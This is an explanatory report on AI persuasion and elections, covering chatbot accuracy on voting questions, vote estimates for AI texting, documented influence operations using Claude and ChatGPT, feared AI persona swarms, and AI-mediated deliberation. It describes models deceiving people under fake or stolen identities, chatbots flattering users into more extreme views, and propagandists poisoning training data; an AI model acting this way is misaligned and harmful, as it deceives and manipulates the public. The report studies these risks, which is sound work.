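- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error.

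The studies differ partly because they counted different things. More than half of the 29% were correct answers that left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose ten states where the rules had often changed or were in dispute, which makes errors more likely. Forum AI asked about political news as well as voting.

Some chatbots answer election questions much more accurately than others. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 89% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as accurate and complete, compared with 64% from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61% from Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Innovating for the Public Good's study, one in 10 of ChatGPT's answers about voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in three of Claude's. All the models in de la Fuente and colleagues' study did worse in Spanish, where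 the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%.

Few voters are likely to lose their vote this way. About 40% of the people who used chatbots for election information asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. If each of them got one answer, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, then:

**0.08 × 0.40 × 0.059 ≈ 0.0019, or about one adult in 530**

Many of those people would have noticed the mistake or voted correctly anyway. For the errors to favour a candidate, they would also have to affect one side's supporters more than the other's. The poor answers in Spanish could have that effect in a district with many Spanish speakers.

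### How many votes?

A rough estimate of what a persuasion programme is worth comes from multiplying four numbers:

**votes gained = people contacted × share who reply × effect × share that lasts**

The table uses an example district where 300,000 people vote and the winner is ahead by 1,000 votes, a third of a percentage point. It compares the votes a campaign might gain from an AI texting programme with the extra votes it might gain by coaching its volunteers.

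| | AI texting | Coached volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 200,000 (assumed) | 20,000 (assumed) |
| Share who reply | 5% (low end of a vendor's range) | 25% (assumed) |
| Effect on vote choice | 3 pp (within the range for Harris and Trump) | 1 pp (estimated gain from coaching) |
| Share that lasts until the vote | one-third | one-third |
| **Votes gained** | **100** | **17** |

The effects are generous because they assume that a one-point change on an opinion scale means a one-point change in votes. The 1-point effect for coaching comes from the trial with elite debaters and could be zero. Its confidence interval corresponds to a range from a loss of 8 votes to a gain of 42.

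A voter who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 100 switches change the lead by 200 votes, a fifth of the 1,000 needed to tie. The coached volunteers' 17 extra switches would change the lead by about 33 votes.

As a share of the 300,000 votes, the texting programme changes the lead by 0.07 percentage points. Some elections are that close. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A texting programme that reached the same share of Florida's voters would have gained about 2,000 votes. But in such a close election, almost anything could be decisive, including a few more volunteers or better weather.

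The next table changes one assumption at a time for the texting programme, which gains 100 votes in the original calculation.

| Assumption | Low value | Votes gained | High value | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reply | 1% | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| Effect | 1.5 pp | 50 | 10 pp | 333 |
| Share that lasts | one-seventh | 43 | all of it | 300 |

The programme gains about four votes with all three low values and 2,000 with all three high values, enough to overturn a lead of nearly 4,000.

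The share of people who reply has the widest range, and the evidence for it is poor. Marty Santalucia of the texting company Vector Political told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond. But Santalucia also said the company had sent 2.5 million messages that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 messages. Both figures could be right if many people reply only to refuse, or if the company texts each person several times. The lower figure is probably the better guide for persuasion, because people who reply only to refuse haven't heard an argument.

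With the original effect and persistence, a campaign would need 50,000 conversations to gain the 500 votes that would erase a 1,000-vote lead. Vector Political had reported about half that many conversations by July, across all its clients. At a 5% reply rate, the campaign would have to text a million people, more than live in a typical congressional district.

The effect of each conversation may also be smaller than in the experiments. The head of Convos told NPR that long political texts are over, and that its bots introduce themselves in a sentence and ask a question. In the contest over UK policy, limiting an AI to short messages reduced its effect by about four points and left it no more persuasive than a coached debater. People who reply to a candidate's text are not a random sample, and many may already support the candidate.

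The share that lasts is the easiest of the three figures for campaigns to improve, because they can hold their conversations close to the vote. Raising it from a third to 100% would still leave the texting programme at 300 votes.

### Volunteers and friends

For coached volunteers, the number of conversations matters more than the coaching. In the UK policy experiment, laypeople without coaching had an effect of 4.7 points. If volunteers did as well on vote choice, which is optimistic, the 5,000 conversations in the example would gain about 78 votes without coaching. Coaching would add 17, about as many as recruiting a fifth more volunteers. A campaign with a fixed budget should probably compare the costs of coaching and recruiting, including the canvassing hours lost to training.

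People usually answer their friends, so a friend's message has an advantage in reply rate, the figure that matters most to the texting programme. People also know who is writing when a friend or relative texts them, whereas one voter who was getting up to five political texts a day told NPR that "you really can't tell who they're coming from".

There is good evidence that friends' involvement can increase turnout, but not that it changes which candidate people choose. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned American Facebook users to see a reminder to vote, the same reminder with pictures of friends who had said they had voted, or nothing. Voting records showed that turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw their friends' pictures than in either of the other groups. The reminder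 alone had no detectable effect. Facebook chose the words and the pictures, so this was much weaker contact than a message written by a friend.

Suppose a campaign persuades 2,000 supporters to write to five friends each, and 60% of the friends reply, making 6,000 conversations. If these conversations have the layperson's effect of 4.7 points without coaching, and a third of that effect lasts, they would gain 94 votes. Coaching that adds 1 point would gain another 20 if the same share lasts. A coach that got supporters to write to their friends at all could therefore matter much more than one that improved what they wrote.

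These numbers could be too high because friends tend to have similar politics. Many of the 10,000 would already support the candidate, so the gain would come mainly from getting them to vote. But a friend may also be more persuasive than the strangers in the experiments, which would make the gain larger. No trial has compared coached and uncoached messages between friends during an election, so the 1-point gain may not apply to them.

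### When both sides use AI

If both campaigns reach the same number of voters and persuade equally well, their gains cancel out. Any effect on the result depends on differences between them, such as one side starting earlier, having a larger list of phone numbers or knowing better which voters are undecided. If Republicans did adopt AI texting faster than Democrats in 2026, any advantage would shrink as Democrats caught up.

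Even if both campaigns use AI equally, one may still come out ahead. Suppose each campaign's AI holds 10,000 conversations with the other side's supporters and a third of the effect lasts. Based on Lin and colleagues' American results, the pro-Harris side would gain 130 votes and the pro-Trump side 50 to 77, depending on which of two published figures is right. Harris's net gain of 53 to 80 votes might come from better arguments, from the information available to the models, or from Trump voters being easier to persuade that year. A campaign couldn't count on the same advantage against a different opponent.

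These estimates also assume that each voter hears from only one side. In the studies by Lin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, each participant talked to an AI that argued for one position, but a voter in a close district may hear from both campaigns in the same evening. The second conversation might undo the first, or the voter might stop answering. If every campaign texts more because AI makes it cheap, every campaign's reply rate will probably fall.

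## What do propagandists gain from language models?

Influence operations are organised efforts to shift opinion that, unlike campaign texts, usually hide who is behind them. A language model could help the people running one by writing their text more cheaply, writing more convincing text, or acting as a persuasion coach that advises them on whom to approach and what to say. Good evidence shows that models make propaganda cheaper, and some evidence suggests that AI-written propaganda persuades about as well as propaganda written by people. Operators have also asked models for advice, in one case during live conversations, but no published evidence shows that the advice helped them persuade anyone.

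### People and GPT-3 as a team

*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early test of what a language model could do for propagandists. The researchers tried GPT-3 on six tasks that most disinformation campaigns involve. These included repeating and elaborating a given story, inventing new ones, and writing messages for members of particular groups, according to Route Fifty's *Report Highlights How AI Could Amplify Future Disinformation Campaigns* (2021). One exercise, mentioned in CSET's *Can AI Write Disinformation?*, was to change Americans' minds about sanctions on China.

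The researchers treated GPT-3 as half of a "human-machine team", because the quality of its text depended on the instructions a person wrote. Such teams could produce credible messages for a chosen audience within minutes. Global Government Forum's *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn* (2021) reports that the researchers did not expect GPT-3 to replace everyone in a disinformation operation, but thought it would let people write decent messages on a much larger scale. In Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), co-author Ben Buchanan said operators could try many versions of a message "and see what sticks". The researchers imagined managers giving instructions to a machine instead of a team of writers, then choosing the best results.

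This is almost the reverse of coaching, because the person guides the model and judges its output. It also doesn't show whether a credible message persuades anyone.

### Is AI propaganda more convincing?

*How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and Grossman, 2024) compared propaganda from covert foreign campaigns with articles GPT-3 wrote on the same topics. The researchers tested six of the original English-language articles and the GPT-3 versions on Americans, and found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as the originals. Stanford HAI notes that they registered the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

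A little human work made GPT-3's articles about as persuasive as human-written propaganda. Vice's *AI-Generated Propaganda Is Just as Persuasive as the Real Thing* describes how the researchers first dropped two GPT-3 articles that didn't argue the intended point. Of the people who read the rest, 45.6% agreed with the propaganda, statistically indistinguishable from the result for the human-written articles. The researchers then corrected the grammar of the human-written articles and gave the model a short statement of the point to argue. The articles it wrote from this material were more persuasive than the human-written ones.

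Dropping the two stray articles seems fair, because a real propagandist would also read the output before publishing it. But the originals needed their grammar corrected, so they were not hard to beat. Goldstein and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that AI can match ordinary propaganda than that it can write unusually persuasive propaganda. The human-machine team still relied on people to choose the point and discard failures, but this takes far less time than writing the articles. Newer models probably need less of this help.

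### Twice as many articles

BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed DCWeekly, a Russian-backed propaganda website, in December 2023. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, then studied the site before and after its operators adopted AI tools. They examined nearly 23,000 articles, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and found that the site had doubled its output while its articles remained as persuasive as before. They concluded that AI had begun to change the scope of such campaigns as well as their size.

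This evidence comes from one site, with no comparison to a similar site that did not adopt AI. The site's backers may have raised its budget at the same time, or there may have been more news to write about. The finding on persuasiveness fits Goldstein and colleagues' experiment and suggests that AI helped the operators publish more articles but did not make the articles more persuasive.

How much that is worth depends on the readers:

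**people persuaded = articles × real readers per article × share of readers persuaded**

If AI doubles the number of articles on a propaganda site, and readers per article and the share of readers persuaded stay the same, the site persuades twice as many people. But if the same visitors spread their reading over twice as many articles, each article gets half as many readers and the site persuades no more people than before.

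Lower costs also let smaller players produce propaganda. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said AI had lowered costs enough for many more firms to sell disinformation services. A single operator in rural Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories in support of the country's ousted ruling party, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that the non-profit Reset Tech and the software company Check First found 587 pieces of content from one pro-Russian campaign over eight months. The campaign made most of them with AI, and often told the same story in several pieces.

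### Who used AI, and whom they reached

Much of the evidence on how propagandists use language models comes from AI companies, which can read their users' requests. The table shows four cases, the first two from Anthropic and the others from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

| Who acted | What the model did | Audience | How investigators found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency, for paying clients | Wrote and slanted news for about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement with 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Anthropic was already investigating operations in the region |
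| A Russian-speaking manager in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts and posts for a radio station, and scored its staff | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets | The All Eyes on Wagner project sent a tip |
| A user probably based in Russia, writing about African politics | Wrote social media posts and long articles | About 3,000 followers on the largest known Facebook page; articles on African news sites | Meta, which owns Facebook, sent a lead |
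| A person linked to Chinese law enforcement | Edited reports on a campaign against a Japanese politician, after refusing to plan it | At most four views for a video and 108 for a meme | OpenAI matched the user's reports to hashtags online |

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One (content that stays within one community on one platform) to Six. The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether it persuades. The French agency's network reached Category Two. The radio station and the articles on African news sites reached Category Four, because established outlets carried the material. Anthropic found that most content in its nine cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest genuine reach came through state media.

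Another Russian operation suggests that a tweet's reach may depend heavily on the account's existing audience. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while another from an account with 827 followers got 57.

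OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The figures support this, but follower count doesn't explain the whole difference in views. The bigger account had about 725 times as many followers but got about 2,600 times as many views. The tweets also differed in wording, and six tweets are too few to separate the effect of wording from luck.

Followers and a reputation are hard to gain honestly or quickly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who tried to fake a reputation by promoting a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. Its website listed famous scholars as experts, and 34 of the 36 articles that investigators checked were copies of work published elsewhere. ChatGPT wrote only the posts advertising the site and some related commentary. Most posts got few views, although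 the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operators could steal all the text they needed, but they lacked an institution that people already trusted.

### When operators asked for advice

Some operators wanted strategic advice as well as text. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the operators had gone ahead without its advice.

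The campaign's tiny audience may have had causes other than the lack of a coach. According to the user's reports, the campaign had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and its operators ran Chinese AI models on their own computers. They may have got the advice from one of those models. The platforms had also removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, according to the user.

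The Rybar user asked for help with campaigns in Africa. ChatGPT edited a proposal for an election interference team, and the user sketched options for a campaign in Madagascar. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals, so the model may have been more useful to Rybar for selling campaigns than for influencing people.

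OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar use. Operators who probably worked for a private Chinese company posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. Their posts got little or no engagement. They also had ChatGPT edit reports on how to build believable Facebook personas and reach more people. Here too, the operators seem to have come up with the strategy themselves and used the model to improve the write-up.

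The clearest case of coaching comes from espionage. Anthropic found an operator, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, using Claude to try to recruit people in Syria as informants on Uyghur fighters. The operator didn't speak Arabic. Claude assessed which people seemed approachable, drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived and advised the operator during the conversations. It also played the role of an Arabic-speaking expert and checked whether the messages were convincing.

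This is close to the coach that Kokotajlo described, with records of the targets and advice on what to say next. The trial with debaters measured how much a coach adds for people who already argue well, whereas this operator could hardly have held the conversations at all without Claude or an interpreter. A coach may therefore matter most when it makes a conversation possible, as it could for a campaign that wants its supporters to write to their friends.

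But Anthropic doesn't report that anyone agreed to become an informant. The operator was also offering money, so even a successful recruitment would not show that the advice was persuasive. A method that takes days for each target is also poorly suited to changing many people's opinions.

Other operators use the model to try to persuade people directly. In an operation that Anthropic links to an exiled Iranian opposition group, Claude learned an activist's style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, then wrote to his contacts under his stolen identity. The contacts already knew the activist, so the operation avoided the problem that the fake think tank faced. The operators also had the model draw up profiles of people inside Iran. Again, there is no evidence of what the conversations achieved.

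Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes an earlier operation that sold political influence to clients. The operation used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts and make tactical decisions about how they should engage with other users. It reached tens of thousands of real accounts, but that doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind.

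### Why the known cases are a poor sample

These cases can't show how common AI-assisted propaganda is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse, so the average operator may be less sophisticated than the published cases suggest. But careful operators are also more likely to escape detection. Three Iranian operators in Anthropic's report hid their location from the company's systems but repeatedly told the chatbot their institutions and jobs.

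Each company also sees only what happens on its own models. TurnTo23's *Evolution, not revolution* reports that many of the networks OpenAI had disrupted used ChatGPT alongside models such as Claude and DeepSeek. An operator who runs a downloaded model on a private computer never appears in a company's records. Companies may also get less outside help, because three US agencies have cut the offices that shared information with them about foreign influence operations, according to Axios.

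The audience figures are uncertain for other reasons too. Once an operation is live, Anthropic has to rely on public evidence to follow it. It banned some operators before they could build an audience, so the bans may partly explain their failure. The companies also look good when they report that they caught an operation early and that it had little effect. OpenAI had a more direct interest in the data centre case, because that campaign attacked the AI industry's expansion. The same report covers a separate campaign connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

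The operators' own figures are also unreliable. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build a platform that managed about 1,000 fake accounts and sorted Malaysian voters by constituency. Its dashboard recorded millions of views for one official's account, but users could set how many artificial views a target should receive. A client could therefore pay for high view counts without reaching any voters.

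Goldstein warned Micah Hanks of The Debrief that using AI in a campaign doesn't mean the campaign is effective. The threat reports have no control group, so they can't measure influence.

### Could swarms of AI personas do better?

Some researchers expect future propaganda operations to be much more capable. In the *Science* policy article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn about large groups of AI personas that pursue a common goal. Each persona would have a lasting identity and memory. The group would vary its messages, adapt to people's reactions and operate across platforms with little human supervision.

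Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and agreement is stronger evidence when those people formed their views independently. Suppose the father reads ten comments by apparently unconnected neighbours who say the flu vaccine made them ill. He may treat them as ten separate experiences, even though one operator produced them all. The comments don't need to be especially persuasive individually, so an operation could gain by posting many of them even if AI writes no better than a person.

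Schroeder and colleagues present this as a conditional risk that depends on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. They also discuss an obvious counterexample, the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had no detectable effect on users' opinions or turnout. 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They think the case shows the limits of human labour, which is expensive and slow to adapt, and argue that AI could remove those limits. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so opinions and turnout don't fully measure its success.

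The same figures could instead mean that the main obstacle was distribution, or getting content to people who don't already follow the source. The threat reports partly support this view. The operations they describe had cheap, fluent text, yet most still failed to find an audience. In one campaign about a Russian accused of leading a cult in Argentina, instructions called for each fake account to post 20 times a day. OpenAI found that most of the comments were replies to articles the operation had written itself, and that its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions.

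Propagandists with few readers also struggle to learn which messages work. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms might run millions of small tests to find out. Suppose 1% of readers like a post and a better version would raise this to 1.3%. By the standard formula, an operator would need about 20,000 views of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few of the posts in the threat reports came close to that. Even with enough views, likes would only identify the more popular version, which may not be the one that changed more people's minds.

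These arguments apply less to personas that spend months taking part in a community. In the secret experiment on Reddit, AI accounts without a following found readers because the forum's users had asked strangers to argue with them. Many local groups and comment sections also show replies from accounts with no followers. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, the researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein discuss how AI may let fake personas respond more to other users, whereas older ones often gave themselves away with spam or misused slang.

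Language models may also make it easier to gain trust under a false identity. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the warning to Africa and describes how operators could give personas local names, accents, religious symbols and political memories so that they seem to belong. This is a scenario, and no one has measured such an operation. Still, the Syrian case shows that a model can already produce a dialect the operator doesn't speak.

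No operation in the threat reports clearly fits the description of a swarm in full. The Iranian opposition network comes fairly close, since its AI agent had lasting memory files and could keep producing content without a person directing each session, but a committee of people still approved material. It is hard to know what the lack of closer examples means, because an operation that passed for ordinary conversation would be the least likely to appear in a report. In Marcus's *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, one of the *Science* article's co-authors complains that platforms withhold the data outside researchers need to detect swarms.

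Some harms, such as harassment, don't require a large audience, because the messages only have to reach the victim. According to the Chinese user's reports, operators provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted his account but couldn't confirm why.

Propagandists can also publish text to influence what language models learn. Schroeder and colleagues point to Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that repeats articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors. They think the articles are meant mainly to be collected by software that gathers training text for language models. They don't measure how much false material models learn this way. But if a model did learn a false claim about vaccines from such a site, it could repeat the claim to the daughter as advice, and her father would then hear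 it from someone he trusts.

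## What happens to public debate when many people have such help?

Kokotajlo and Barnes both expected AI persuasion to change public debate as a whole. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo predicted fewer, more powerful ideologies. Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, feared that people would shut out opposing sources to avoid being manipulated by a rival's AI. Both wrote before ChatGPT existed, and later evidence supports some steps in their reasoning better than it supports their conclusions.

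### Fewer and stronger ideologies?

Kokotajlo pictured ideological movements using persuasion tools to convert outsiders and to protect their own followers from rivals. If every movement had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change. But he expected the tools to be unevenly spread, because bigger movements have more money and data for building them and because the tools improve with use. He still thought the overall damage to public reasoning would be modest.

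So far, more money and data seem to add little persuasiveness. In the levers study, personal data hardly helped, and training on past conversations added little to the persuasiveness of commercial models, which anyone can use cheaply. A big movement probably gains more from the size of its audience than from better software, though one that recorded millions of conversations might learn things the researchers could not.

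The idea that AI could harden existing beliefs has more support. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes experiments in which chatbots that validated users' opinions made those opinions more extreme and more certain. Participants thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones biased, although both were equally slanted. But a chatbot that flatters each believer may strengthen many individual versions of the same creed, which could lead to more splinter groups, whereas Kokotajlo expected fewer.

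Barnes cites surveys from 2016 in which about 25% of people in the UK and 40% in the US said they would be unhappy if their child married a supporter of the other party. If AI made persuasion much more effective, she argues, such parents would have a stronger reason to keep their children away from the other side's material. In the extreme case, she fears, society would split into isolated groups that could hardly cooperate.

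There are small signs of such wariness. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that a chatbot was biased against their party, their willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again fell by 0.20 standard deviations. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. People found a chatbot less acceptable than a human campaigner and more of a threat to their freedom to form opinions. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future, but they were not clearly less willing to take part in the conversation. They had similar objections to openly persuasive contact, even when it came from a person.

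Someone who blocks every campaign bot may still hear opposing views when arguing with a brother-in-law. If people do retreat to those they trust, a coached friend or relative may be one of the few persuaders they still listen to, at least until they start to wonder who is coaching their friends. Barnes herself warned that most past worries about a decline in public reasoning had turned out to be wrong.

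### Does the truth win when every side argues well?

Kokotajlo considered the more hopeful possibility that the side that is right might win more often if every side of a debate had powerful software for making arguments. He thought this possible but unlikely, because two decades of the internet and big data did not seem to have made true claims more likely to prevail. That is weak evidence, since much else about politics and the media changed in those years.

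The quiz by Liu and colleagues allows a rough test of whether persuasion favors the truth. Compared with people who took it alone, those who heard Claude argue for the right answer made about 62% fewer errors, while those who heard it argue for the wrong answer got about 22% fewer questions right. For human persuaders, the figures were 50% and 11%. The truth had an advantage in both cases, but a smaller one with Claude (nearly three to one, against four and a half to one).

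The advantage of arguing for the truth may depend on what listeners already know. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used two-option questions so hard that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right. On these questions, arguing for the truth helped only when the listener had been very confident at the start. Few people know enough about most questions of public policy for the truth to have this advantage.

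Feedback did far more to help participants tell reliable AIs from unreliable ones. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Voters rarely get such prompt feedback on arguments about tax or asylum.

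In both studies, each listener heard only one persuader. An opponent with equally good tools could expose false claims and so provide some of the missing feedback, though the listener would still have to judge who was right. Kokotajlo conceded that the truth might win in some areas if people set the rules of the debate. A court, for example, makes both sides show their evidence and answer each other, which private conversations do not.

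AI persuasion could also leave people better informed, since it works largely by supplying information. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this depends on what the AI persuasion replaces. Much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading, and in their experiments some models were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate. People may also be unable to absorb so many claims. Even accurate conversations may not prepare them for the next false claim. The 2025 paper *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that such dialogues build no lasting skill at telling true from false.

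### Who gains influence?

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Whoever can get and deploy the best systems, probably large companies, campaigns and states, could gain influence. Or, if everyone has equal access, the suppliers could gain it, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. But cheap advocacy could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals.

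Cheap advocacy can narrow one kind of inequality while widening another. In this invented example, a small charity holds 1,000 text conversations and a large company holds 10,000. At first, the charity's volunteers are as persuasive as the random laypeople in the UK policy experiment, and the company's staff are as persuasive as the elite debaters. Both organizations then switch to having an AI hold the conversations.

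| | Charity (total points moved) | Company (total points moved) | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People persuade | 1,000 × 4.7 = 4,700 | 10,000 × 8.3 = 83,000 | 18 to 1 | 78,300 |
| AI persuades | 1,000 × 13 = 13,000 | 10,000 × 13 = 130,000 | 10 to 1 | 117,000 |

The company keeps its advantage in reach but no longer has one in skill. Its lead shrinks as a ratio but grows in absolute terms. When AI persuades people directly, the company also doesn't need to pay for each conversation, so it could hold many more if it could find the listeners. Coaching still requires people to hold the conversations, so it would change their number less.

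Suppliers of language models have limited power to stop people from getting help to argue a position. All four commercial models that Chen and colleagues tested argued the side they were given every time, and when ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, the operators went ahead without it. Anyone can also download a capable model and run it privately. Suppliers may have more influence over people who haven't made up their minds. The experiments with opinionated writing assistants suggest that slanted suggestions can change what such people write and think, and a few companies provide the assistants that most people use.

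It is hard to say whether AI helps weak advocates more than strong ones. Röttger and colleagues found that AI changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. But seeming more confident doesn't necessarily make a writer more persuasive, and the researchers did not test whether weak writers gained the most persuasive power. In Luo and colleagues' first sales experiment, the lowest-ranked agents gained little from coaching.

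Some people are little heard in public debate for reasons other than a lack of skill. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which adding a language model to mixed groups of Afghans discussing contentious issues widened the range of ideas that women contributed. Barnes suggested that AI might also help populist causes in the United States, because journalists, academics and creative professionals there lean left and few of them produce material for the other side.

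### When many voices sound alike

If many people use the same few models, their arguments may become harder to tell apart. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, writers seemed more alike to readers on 22 of 29 measures when AI helped with their paragraphs. How confident they seemed varied about 15% less. Most of the variety remained, but readers were less able to tell a firm opinion from a hesitant one.

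Similar arguments can also make support look stronger than it is. Suppose a council receives 300 letters against a new road, and 200 of the writers asked a chatbot for reasons. All the letters may express real opposition, but if those 200 make the same four points, they give the council no more arguments than one of them would. Enríquez and colleagues note that people tend to treat related sources as independent and so become too confident in what those sources repeat. Schroeder and colleagues warned about false consensus created by fake personas, but here every writer is real and nobody intends to deceive.

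Readers who know that AI help is common may start to doubt everyone, including people who write without it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, a 2026 paper, describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles that people had written themselves. Readers trusted the hosts less when a label falsely said they had used an AI writing assistant. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that such penalties arise when readers believe that some of the text comes from AI and some does not, as is the case in most public debate today.

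The damage seems greatest when a message matters because of who sent it. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one reader doubted that an apology written with even a little AI help could be sincere, and another wanted encouragement to be in the sender's own voice. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people consider messages labelled as AI-assisted less informative about the sender's moral character.

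Arguments seem to suffer less from suspicion of AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, which fits the results of Karinshak and colleagues' vaccine study. A reader can judge a statistic without trusting the person who quotes it, but judging a claim like "I lost my job because of this law" requires trusting the person who makes it. Suspicion of AI may therefore do most harm to people whose best argument is their own experience, such as the daughter who worries about her father.

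### AI that helps people understand each other

AI could also mediate public debate instead of coaching the advocates. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

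The machine works through private written exchanges:

1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank them.
4. Software counts the predicted rankings as votes, and the people rank the leading statements themselves.
5. They criticise the winner, and the machine repeats the process with their criticisms.

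In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed.

In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member also acted as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and the human mediators' 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs with brief training, so the result is weak evidence about how professionals would do.

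The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided:

**group agreement = |% who agree − % who disagree|**

Agreement rose by about eight points on average, on a scale where a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. For groups of five with nobody neutral, that is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. The effect is modest, though in one set of groups the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

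Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. But those people never talked to each other, so the comparison can't show that the machine is better than ordinary discussion. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation may matter more than AI.

The machine's statements reflected minority as well as majority opinions. In divided groups, an average of 29% of members held the minority view, and the first statements gave that view a weight of 29%. The weight rose to 36% after the criticisms. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

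Critics object more to the goal of consensus than to the reported results. Volpe questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), he argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the machine narrows politics and gives humans a secondary role.

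The machine's designers reply that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records their disagreement. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but a weaker defence of the training, which rewarded approval. People can approve of a vague or mistaken text, and the machine does not check facts. The rule for counting votes is also a political choice, because a different rule could give minorities more or less weight. The designers think the method could handle hundreds of people, but they tested it on groups of up to five. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still find time to read, write and come back.

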